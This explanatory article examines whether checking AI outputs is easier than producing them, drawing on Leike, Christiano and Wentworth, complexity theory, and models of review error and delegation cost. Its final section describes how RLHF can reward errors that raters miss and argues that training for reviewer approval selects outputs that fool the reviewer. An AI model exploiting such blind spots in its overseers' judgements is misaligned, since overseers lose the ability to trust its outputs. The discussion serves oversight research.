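# The generation–verification gap: when users can check what an AI produces

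## What checking an output involves, and how its cost compares with producing it

The generation–verification gap is the difference between the effort of producing an output, such as an answer, a program or a report (generation), and the effort of deciding whether it is correct (verification). The user benefits when checking takes less effort than producing, and people who hand work to an AI system usually assume that it does.

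Checking an output is sometimes much easier than producing it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the word for a speech that an actor gives alone on stage. They know the word but can't recall it, so when the chatbot answers "soliloquy", they recognise it as correct within a second. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a paper on recall failures in language models, cites psychology research from 1965 showing that people recognise information they cannot produce.

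Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent to change how a booking system stores its records. The agent returns a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before merging) that modifies forty files, none of which the user wrote. The user can start the program and see that it still takes a booking. Checking whether it loses a booking when two customers confirm at the same moment is much harder, and may take as long as writing the change would have. The code may be plausible but wrong, meaning that it passes the usual checks but would fail a stricter one.

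Whether checking an output seems slow depends on whose production time it is compared with. An AI system can draft in minutes what takes a professional a day, so checking nearly always looks slow compared with the AI's own time. The user's choice depends on the review ratio, the time needed to check an output divided by the time a skilled person would need to produce it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, gives both times for a set of 220 tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, a ratio of about 27%. Both averages are rough, because the experts reported their own working times and the assessors were ranking competing versions, which is less demanding than confirming every figure in one of them.

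### Time, competence and specification

A check can fall short because the reviewer lacks time, competence, or a clear specification. A specification is a formal or informal statement of what a correct output must do.

Users most visibly lack time to check outputs, though an output's length is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief reply can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced the output.

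More time does not help someone who cannot tell a sound method from a bad one. Celik and Al-Hashimi treat this as a separate pressure, since a claim that an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. Even programmers can differ on whether checking code is easier than writing it. In *Generate but verify*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob Carpenter describes asking chatbots for data-handling code that he can never remember exactly but can confirm is correct on sight. A reader replies that he usually finds it harder to spot a subtle bug than to write the code.

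A bounded check has a fixed procedure and a definite end, such as running a test or substituting a solution into an equation, and can be done with little competence. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) observes that a student who could not have solved a differential equation can still substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides agree. Osano argues that judging whether the equation was the right model of, for example, a growing population has no such procedure and takes essentially the competence needed to do the work, and often more. With code, a user can run a given test to its end, but no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is correct, a result that goes back to the halting problem.

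Even a reviewer with ample time and skill can be unable to check an output if there is no clear standard to check it against. A request to "make the report more persuasive", for example, gives nothing definite to test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a paper on language models that write their own marking criteria, argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that writing the specification is itself a generation task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, also lists users' subjective and changing criteria for correctness among the obstacles to checking. The 27% above comes from a set in which graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, whereas everyday requests often give a reviewer less to check against.

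### Finding and checking in computer science: P and NP

Computer scientists can compare exactly the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it. Factoring, for example, means splitting a number into the primes that multiply to give it. To factor 2,021 by hand, one tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the fourteenth prime, 43, divides it and leaves 47. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with the size of the number, and internet security relies on it. In an example from *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on a mathematics blog, a computer can confirm the two 1,000-digit prime factors of a number in a split second, but finding them from the number alone is practically impossible.

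P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP when phrased as "does this number have a factor between 1 and k?", because the factor itself is evidence for a "yes". Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which remains open, asks whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve. Both classes describe how work grows with input size, and both assume an exact test of a right answer.

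### The user's gap and the model's own gap

Researchers who train language models also use "generation–verification gap" for a different quantity. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model answers each question many times, grades its own answers, and keeps those it grades well. The gap is the average score of the answers after this filtering minus the average score before it. For example, if half of a model's answers are right before filtering and 60% are right afterwards, the gap is ten percentage points.

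Song and colleagues measure a gain in accuracy, whereas the user's gap is a difference in effort, and either can exist without the other. They found that the smallest models they tested had no ability to grade their own answers, but a person with a calculator can still check such a model's sums. Conversely, a model that filters its own legal memos well will send out fewer bad ones, but the client who receives a memo will find it no easier to judge. Their definition also allows one model to grade another's answers, which is closer to the job of an AI reviewer, an AI system that checks outputs made by people or by other AI systems.

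In what follows, "the gap" means the user's gap unless the text says otherwise.

### Checking as the last of three steps

The effort needed to check an output depends largely on what the user and the AI agreed beforehand. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides work with an AI into three steps: agreeing on what the system should do (specification alignment), agreeing on how it should do it (process alignment), and assessing the result (evaluation alignment). In the paper's running example, a user asks for a to-do app. Before starting, the assistant might say that it will write the app in JavaScript and let users add and delete items, and then name the libraries it will use. At the end, the user runs the app to see whether it does what they wanted. A user who agreed to a list of features can test those features, while one who gave only a brief request has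 to decide what the app should do while testing it.

Terry and colleagues also distinguish verifying an output, which means establishing that it meets the user's aim, from understanding it, which is more demanding. Users can often verify a generated picture at a glance. Proofs can be harder to verify. Twelve referees worked for four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and reported that they could not certify it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a model still fails at the evaluation step if its answers are correct but its users cannot verify them.

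*SPEAR* (2026) applies the three steps to agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and act for the user. Checking an agent's work at the end may be too late, so when an action could have serious consequences or can't be undone, Terry and colleagues recommend that the user confirm the system's interpretation of the request before it acts.

### How many wrong outputs get through

A reviewer can err in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the reviewer passes, and its rate, β, is the share of wrong outputs passed. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects, and its rate, α, is the share of correct outputs rejected. If w is the share of all outputs that are wrong, then wβ of the total are wrong and accepted, and (1 − w)(1 − α) are correct and accepted. So:

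share of accepted outputs that are wrong = wβ / (wβ + (1 − w)(1 − α))

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer passes 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 accepted outputs, 8 are wrong. Review has cut the share of errors from 20% to 10%, but it has also rejected 8 correct outputs.

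The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends heavily on how often the AI errs. With the same reviewer, about 31% of accepted outputs are wrong if half of all outputs are wrong, but only about 2% if 5% are. Users therefore can't judge how far to trust the outputs they have accepted from a study's false-acceptance rate alone. The formula also shows that review lowers the share of errors only if the reviewer accepts wrong outputs less often than correct ones (β < 1 − α). Approving everything or deciding by coin toss leaves that share unchanged.

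These calculations assume that the reviewer's rates stay fixed as the AI improves, which is optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, users saw less value in continuing to check after repeated success. If β rises as w falls, the user loses part of the benefit of a better model.

### When delegation pays

Delegation is worthwhile if prompting, checking, redoing rejected work and the harm of missed errors are together a smaller burden than doing the task oneself. Lijo (2026) measures this tradeoff in *Counting the Bandages* with the break-even defect cost, defined as the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors that get through per task.

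Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to prompt and 15 to check. At the rates in the table, the user rejects 20% of outputs and redoes them by hand, which adds 12 minutes on average. Delegating the task therefore takes an average of 32 minutes and saves 28, but 8 tasks in 100 contain a missed error. Dividing 28 by 0.08 gives 350, so delegation is worthwhile if a missed error does less harm than losing 350 minutes of work. A wrong dose might do far more harm than that, while a wrong colour on a slide will do less.

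The calculation assumes that the user's own work is flawless, which overstates the user's accuracy. If the user gets 3% of such tasks wrong unaided, including the ones they redo, delegated work contains 8.6 errors per 100 tasks, compared with 3 for unaided work, and the break-even point rises to 500 minutes.

With the original numbers, skipping the check saves 27 minutes per task but lets through 12 more errors per 100 tasks. If a missed error sets the user back by less than 225 minutes, delegating without checking takes the least time overall. Between 225 and 350 minutes, delegating and checking takes the least time, and above 350, doing the work by hand does. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find the same three regimes in a general model where workers differ in how well they catch errors. A slight difference in that ability can move a worker from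 checked to unchecked delegation.

Real trials seldom report enough to apply the rule. Lijo found one that did, an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them were correct. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% were correct. The help saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100, so it saved time overall only if catching and undoing each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

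Estimates of the time AI saves look better when they leave out the errors reviewers miss. Patwardhan and colleagues add together the model's running time, the expert's review time, and the time for a full redo whenever the model's version is not better than the expert's. GPT-5 ran about 90 times faster than the experts worked, but one attempt followed by review made the whole job only 1.12 times faster. They acknowledge that this total does not account for catastrophic mistakes. Lijo shows that even if no draft ever needed fixing, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

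Lijo models how long a user should keep checking a draft by assuming that each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains exceeds about 0.85%. This threshold is the same whether the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong or 30%. In this model, a better AI therefore shortens the check but leaves the rate of missed errors unchanged, until the AI errs on fewer than 0.85% of drafts and checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the assumption that the chance of detection is constant, and when Lijo tried other patterns, the rate of missed errors did not stay the same.

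All of these calculations treat the harm of a missed error and the time saved as if they fell on the same person. In practice, the worker saves the time, and an employer or client often bears much of the harm. Huang and colleagues show that a worker who considers only the consequences for themselves can then rationally check less than the institution would want, even without bias or misplaced trust.

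## The view that checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike made one of the best-known cases for this view in 2022, while he worked at OpenAI on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He wanted AI systems to take over much of this research while people judged the results. That plan saves labour only if judging the research takes less effort than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he calls the idea that checking is easier than producing "a very general principle that holds across many domains". In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says his own job gets easier if he takes the evaluator's role.

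Leike uses spectator sports as one example. Most football fans could never play professionally, but they can tell who is winning by looking at the scoreboard and which end of the pitch the ball is usually in. He argues that any game worth watching must be like this, because audiences would lose interest if they couldn't follow it. Games have an advantage over much office work because their rules are a specification that everyone accepts before play begins.

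Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defended a more qualified version in the same debate. He said that judging a solution can be hard, and that people can often get it wrong, but that producing one is harder still. John Wentworth, who disagrees with him, guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano considers checking solutions "easy" in some general sense, but Christiano's own comments are about relative difficulty. Christiano thinks people find it easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack on it than to devise one. He sees very large gaps between checking and producing in mathematics, physics and computer science. He expects much smaller gaps in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and places alignment research somewhere in between.

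### Searching, recalling and comparing

Producing an answer often requires a search that checking it may not, as with factoring. Leike points out that most computer scientists believe checking is easier than producing for a large class of problems (the P versus NP question), and that this holds in practice for the methods people have found so far, including methods for finding proofs.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to fiction. A writer has to find a story that is good and new among a vast number of possible ones, while a reader only has to judge the quality of one story. Checking saves less effort if the reviewer has to search too, such as for the flaw that makes a booking system lose a booking.

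Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. Psychologists have proposed that the two draw on partly separate mechanisms in human memory. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest that language models have a further reason to find recognition easier, since confirming a fact usually takes one choice between "true" and "false", while stating it means getting a whole sequence of words right. The advantage is smaller when the wrong answers are plausible. As they note, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London", and a language model's errors are more likely to be plausible ones like "London".

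Comparing two candidates is often easier than scoring one. A reader may be unsure whether a story deserves six or seven out of ten but still be sure that it is better than another. Motwani and colleagues use comparisons because they yield a usable judgment even when absolute quality is ambiguous. Leike gives the example of smartphone buyers, who can compare two phones on battery life or on how they feel in the hand without knowing how to build one. Comparison helps a user choose between drafts, but the better draft can still be wrong.

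### Institutions that check work they could not do

Employers, funders and customers constantly judge work they did not do and often could not do. Leike argues that a company has to assess its employees in far less time than they spend working. If those assessments carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped the assessments would outcompete the rest. He doesn't claim the assessments are accurate. Employers also have an advantage over many AI users because they see months of results before deciding, while a user may have to accept or reject a single output before its consequences appear.

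Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, or about 1% as long. Even so, reviewing committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5%. Committees can also agree because both have overlooked the same flaw. Leike accepts that the figures may be weak evidence about whether the papers advance science, and claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS than to write one that does.

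He also describes what happens when buyers can't check. Testing a nutritional supplement takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most customers can only take the pills and see how they feel. Many supplements lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, and some contain unhealthy contaminants.

Leike also names exceptions to the principle. It is easier to sign your name than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He leaves open how much of the advantage remains when the reviewer can't see the output in use. If code might be too dangerous to run before review, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

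### What an imperfect check is worth

An unreliable check can still improve the result, because an AI system can produce many candidates to choose from. In another essay from 2022, Leike asks what the best of 100 research ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. How good the chosen idea is depends on how accurately the chooser judges quality.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for a simple case. Let G be the true quality of a candidate and P the score that a reviewer gives it, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between them. If G and P are jointly normal, quality splits into a part that the score predicts and a part unrelated to it:

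G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Here Z is random noise, independent of the scores. The reviewer picks the candidate with the highest P. That choice doesn't depend on Z, so the noise averages out to zero, which leaves:

expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. With ρ = 0.5, the expected gain is therefore about 0.88 standard deviations. About 81% of the AI's drafts fall below that level. The table gives the gain for other cases.

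| Candidates | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 (perfect check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.51 |

Extra candidates can make up for a weak check, but only in large numbers. A reviewer with ρ = 0.5 needs 32 candidates to match what a perfect reviewer gets from 4. Software can score 32 drafts in very little time. A person who spends three minutes on each will need more than an hour and a half, and may do better to check one draft properly.

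The formula assumes that the drafts are independent draws and that scores and quality are jointly normal, so that a high score is as informative as a middling one. It also measures the gain in standard deviations of the AI's own drafts. Choosing among them therefore helps little if they are nearly identical or all rest on the same mistake, and the best of 16 may still not be good enough to use.

When these assumptions fail, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the gain from checking. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, an automatic checker with a correlation of about 0.5 chose among 4,096 short candidate programs. The formula predicts half the gain of a perfect check, but the checker achieved only about a third. Language models that judged code did much better than predicted. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality, but they achieved 74% of the gain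 of a perfect check with 32 candidates, because they were good at picking out the top ones. A version of the formula that uses only the judge's ranking of the candidates, and not the exact scores, predicted the language models' results with a median error of about 4%.

Choosing from more candidates can make the result worse. Reddy M and Karmakar built a checker that judged programs only by surface features, such as which operations they contained, and measured a program's quality as the share of eight test cases it passed. A program picked at random scored 0.08. The checker's choices improved up to about 512 candidates, then got worse, scoring 0.10 with 2,048 candidates. Picking by running the programs gave 0.83. The winner among many candidates is often one that the checker overrates, even when nobody has tried to fool the checker. In a larger set of possible programs, the quality of the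 same kind of checker's choices levelled off instead of declining.

### Whether models check better than they produce

Researchers can test this view by asking the same language model to produce answers and to judge them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as which drug cures an imaginary disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could confirm it. The models learned to confirm facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated material then damaged their ability to state the facts far more than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well, which is a false acceptance.

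They found a similar gap in GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, using the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score about half the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a result and one of them was right, a model asked to judge both claims would endorse only the correct one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither. Part of this advantage comes from the form of the question, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct basketball score. Having the model reason for longer did not close the gap.

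The gap depended on how much material the models had to learn from. With very little, they could neither state a fact nor confirm it, and with plenty they could do both about equally well. Davidson and colleagues use this pattern to explain why Song and colleagues had earlier found no gap when testing Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. They suggest the models had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. This explanation fits the earlier result, but a direct test would provide stronger support.

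West and colleagues reported tasks on which models seemed better at producing outputs than at judging them, and called this the "generative AI paradox". Davidson and colleagues reply that those were a different kind of task from recalling facts. They consider it an open question why models are better at checking on some tasks and at producing on others.

Motwani and colleagues had two small models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and pick the story that won most often. Fiction has no correct answer to check against, so they used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to judge the stories. It rated the chosen stories above the models' ordinary ones even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. These results could partly reflect preferences that GPT-5.2 shares with the models it judged. But when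 the researchers trained the smaller model on its own comparisons, people preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time.

The judging criteria also changed during that training, so the result doesn't show how much comparing stories in pairs helped on its own. When the researchers instead trained a model to score well on a fixed checklist, its checklist scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve on the original model's.

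As with the legal memos, a model can be good at judging its own outputs without making them easier for a user to check. Its method may also be too slow for a person. Choosing the best of 16 stories by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. A model can make them quickly, but a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 20 hours. A developer who filters out the answers that the model can tell are wrong can also make the user's job harder in one respect. The user sees fewer errors, but the remaining ones have passed a check and may be harder to spot.

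## The view that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks the idea that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased sample of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he says the intuition often comes from people who have spent a lot of time on the P versus NP question. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can show at most that checking is easier than producing for problems that are easy to check.

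A commenter who defends the argument extends it to ordinary work. People tend to outsource tasks whose results they can judge, because those are the easiest to outsource and the most likely to be profitable. If so, Leike's examples of employers and funders are a similarly biased sample and may not show what happens when people give an AI system the tasks they used to keep for themselves.

### The halting problem

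Wentworth's counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but deciding whether someone else's program halts can be extremely hard. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program halts, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, has been unresolved since 1742.

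No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. If such a program H existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. D would run forever if H's answer was "halts" and stop if H's answer was "runs forever". When given its own text, D would do the opposite of H's answer, so H would be wrong about D. An always-correct H therefore cannot exist.

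Critics reply that Wentworth compares the easiest case of producing with the hardest case of checking. A user who asks for a program that halts can reject one that is hard to check, such as the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, and ask for something simpler. A program with no loops and no functions that call themselves always halts, and a user can easily check that it has neither. For a more complicated program, the producer can supply a proof that it halts, and the user can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. One critic compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Telling whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

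So the difficulty of checking depends on who chooses the output and what they provide with it. Another commenter suggests semiprimes as a cleaner example. A semiprime is the product of two primes, like 2,021 in the factoring example. Making one takes a single multiplication, but no one knows a quick way to confirm that a very large number is a semiprime unless the producer includes the two primes.

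Sending work back only helps if the user can tell that the work is hard to check. A program may seem certain to halt but run forever in one case. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that reviewers can reject or query outputs they are unsure about, so the risky outputs are those they feel sure about but have misjudged. The commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer but gives no figures.

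Someone who produces their own work can also stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever techniques the author chose. This may be part of why Carpenter's reader found it harder to spot a subtle bug than to write the code. A user can reduce this disadvantage by restricting what the AI may produce. Many websites restrict their visitors in the same way, accepting comments in a simple formatting language because it is hard to verify that raw web code is harmless.

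### Refrigerators and other household goods

Wentworth also uses shopping as evidence. He predicts that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed, that made his life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he gives the example of a badly positioned desk and screen. The user adjusts without thinking, their neck hurts hours later, and finding out why takes some investigation.

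Several commenters reply that this shows only that checking isn't easy, while the disputed claim is that it is easier than producing. One says that unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another can tell that a bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make either. A third has found that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever design choices. Nobody in the exchange offers data. Wentworth considers his prediction testable, but says that testing it would take a lot of work because it would require researching many different products in depth.

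Wentworth accepts that some properties are easy to check and that buyers can usually get those, but he argues that they seldom include everything the buyer cares about. Both views can be true of the same case. A user can quickly confirm that an AI's report is readable and the right length, yet never think to ask whether its survey data excluded people who had moved house. For errors of that kind, the false-acceptance rate is close to 100%, however carefully the user checks everything else. A low review ratio can therefore mean that the user checked only the easy properties.

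He uses the choice of a refrigerator to argue that most real-world problems lie outside NP. To put that choice in NP, he would need an exact test of whether a given refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. He says he couldn't write this test even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches those values exactly. If an AI handed him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

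Another commenter replies that P and NP classify well-defined computational problems, and choosing a refrigerator isn't one. If the buyer had a formula that quickly scored any refrigerator, the choice would be in P, since a computer could score them all and pick the highest. This seems mathematically right. The refrigerator is hard to judge because the buyer has no specification, and a faster computer would not supply one. But whoever produces the refrigerator lacks a specification too, so the example doesn't show that producing a good refrigerator is easier than recognising one.

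The difficulty of checking can also vary within one project. A programmer in the same discussion can review a colleague's finished pull request much faster than they could have written it. But when a colleague does only the next step of a larger piece of work, the programmer often gets lost and would rather have done it alone. The programmer also can't judge whether a feature was the right one to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether one person's work was correct. Wentworth describes an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one component may be unable to tell whether that component was at fault.

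### Claims that one example can settle

Anyone can prove the claim "this input crashes the program" by running the program on that input and watching it crash. A single crash refutes the claim "no input crashes the program", but no single successful run proves it. A defender of Wentworth's argument sees this as the main reason checking can be hard, because accepting an output as correct often requires the reviewer to reach a conclusion about every possible input.

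The same difference appears in complexity theory. For programs with a limited input size and running time, the claim "some input crashes it" is in NP, because a crashing input is evidence that a computer can check quickly. The claim "no input crashes it" is in co-NP, a companion class in which such evidence exists when a claim is false. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some true claims of the second type have no short proof.

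Accepting an AI's work usually means accepting a claim about all cases, such as "this system never loses a booking". Sometimes a user can check every case. A report has a finite number of figures, and a computer can try all 65,536 possible inputs to a function that takes a single 16-bit number in moments. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to try. A formal proof can cover them all, but someone has to produce it.

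The defender of Wentworth's view argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. The critic replies that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. This reply is fair, because programmers can't know that no input will crash even their own code, so a stricter standard makes both producing and checking harder. The critic adds that delegation doesn't require catching everything. With fraud, for example, a meaningful chance of being caught may be enough. That is more plausible when the user has an ongoing relationship with the producer, or can tolerate an occasional loss, than when one missed error would be disastrous.

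The critic also points out that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. An AI reviewer could therefore search for flaws and leave people to judge its reports. The critic asks opponents for a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. There is a contest for malicious code disguised as innocent code, and the critic says laypeople can recognise the entries as malicious fairly easily once someone points out the trick.

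The defender objects that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common. The critic suggests looking for flaws that took one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes by carrying out the attack. This would test how hard reports are to confirm, but not whether the search had missed anything. Another commenter says that if an AI keeps finding problems for people to fix, they never reach the point where they can trust its report that everything is fine. The more likely a search was to find an error if there was one, the more confidence people should have when it finds nothing.

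### How much passing tests can establish

With testing, this likelihood can be calculated. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

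upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on no more than about 1% of inputs. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests. At one test per second, that is nearly 35 days. A person who took a minute to check each result would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the results, and the program's actual rate may be much lower. But a low bound can still allow many failures. If the booking system passes 3,000 tests and then handles 10,000 bookings a day, the results are compatible with up to about ten lost bookings a day. If one of the tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the AI then changes the code to fix that failure, the earlier passes no longer count in full, because they came from a different program.

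The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which is often the weakest part of the argument. If the booking system loses a booking only when two customers confirm at the same moment, three million passed tests that simulate one customer at a time would not reveal the fault. Near-duplicate tests add less evidence than their number suggests, because the formula counts each as an independent test. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs, and the first input they try can trigger a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a billion uses.

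Each test also needs a known right answer to compare the output with. A crash is obvious without one, but a wrong total on an invoice may not be. Many requests, such as one for a strategy memo, produce nothing that can be run, so the reviewer has to follow the argument.

### Convincing arguments with hidden flaws

A participant in the 2022 discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that people are too easily persuaded by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography. Making the argument formal is difficult and, in this participant's view, doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. Reviewers trained to be more suspicious would also need to know when they can safely stop looking for counterarguments, since every argument has possible counterarguments,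 which may have flaws of their own. Lijo's stopping rule works only when the reviewer can estimate the chance that an error remains.

Christiano replies that good formal definitions, and good arguments that a definition is inadequate, are still easier to recognise than to produce, as is the case with encryption systems. He adds that many failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have searched for better alternatives if labour had been as cheap as AI could make it.

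The participant answers with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Researchers spent a long time discovering the kinds of attack that a good cipher must resist. The participant guesses that designing AES took about 10% as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. If researchers learned to recognise secure ciphers with certainty, finding one might be trivial compared with the work of learning to recognise them.

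The 10% is a guess, and the comparison depends on how we divide up the effort of learning about possible attacks. That knowledge helps people check every later cipher as well as AES, so the effort per cipher falls as they check more of them. It also helps designers, so not all of that effort counts as checking. A user who reviews hundreds of similar AI outputs may also be able to spread the effort of learning across them, while one who needs a single answer in an unfamiliar field has to do all the learning just to judge that answer.

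Wentworth's defender also cites the unreliability of juries as evidence that an ordinary person may be unable to confirm a real flaw in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer has pointed it out. A commenter replies that courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether juries still err when they understand the criteria and try to apply them.

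### When training selects for approval

Developers often train AI systems on reviewers' judgements, so reviewers can affect which errors remain in the outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they rate highly. If raters regularly pass a certain kind of error, training rewards that error too. This can happen even if the model has no intention to mislead.

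To illustrate the effect, suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. Raters pass 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the answers with a hidden error, but only 10% of the answers with an obvious error. In each round of training, the model learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as among the answers that the raters passed.

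| | Before training | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 78% | 83% |
| Obvious errors | 40% | 7% | almost 0% |
| Hidden errors | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| False-acceptance rate | 26% | 65% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 22% | 17% | 17% |

The model becomes far more accurate, and the user is better off. But the raters now pass most of its wrong answers, and further training with the same raters can't bring the share of wrong answers below about 17%. If the raters passed hidden errors slightly more often than correct answers, further rounds would slowly replace correct answers with hidden errors. The example leaves out other things that might teach the model to be correct, such as automatic tests, and real training is much more complicated.

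Wentworth makes a stronger claim in the discussion of Leike's post. He argues that training an AI to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer automatically rewards research that fools the reviewer, and that checking is then no easier than producing. He reasons that only a tiny fraction of the proposals that look good will actually be good, because "looks good and is good" is a much stricter condition than "looks good". Another participant illustrates this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a proposal picked at random from the promising ones would almost certainly fail.

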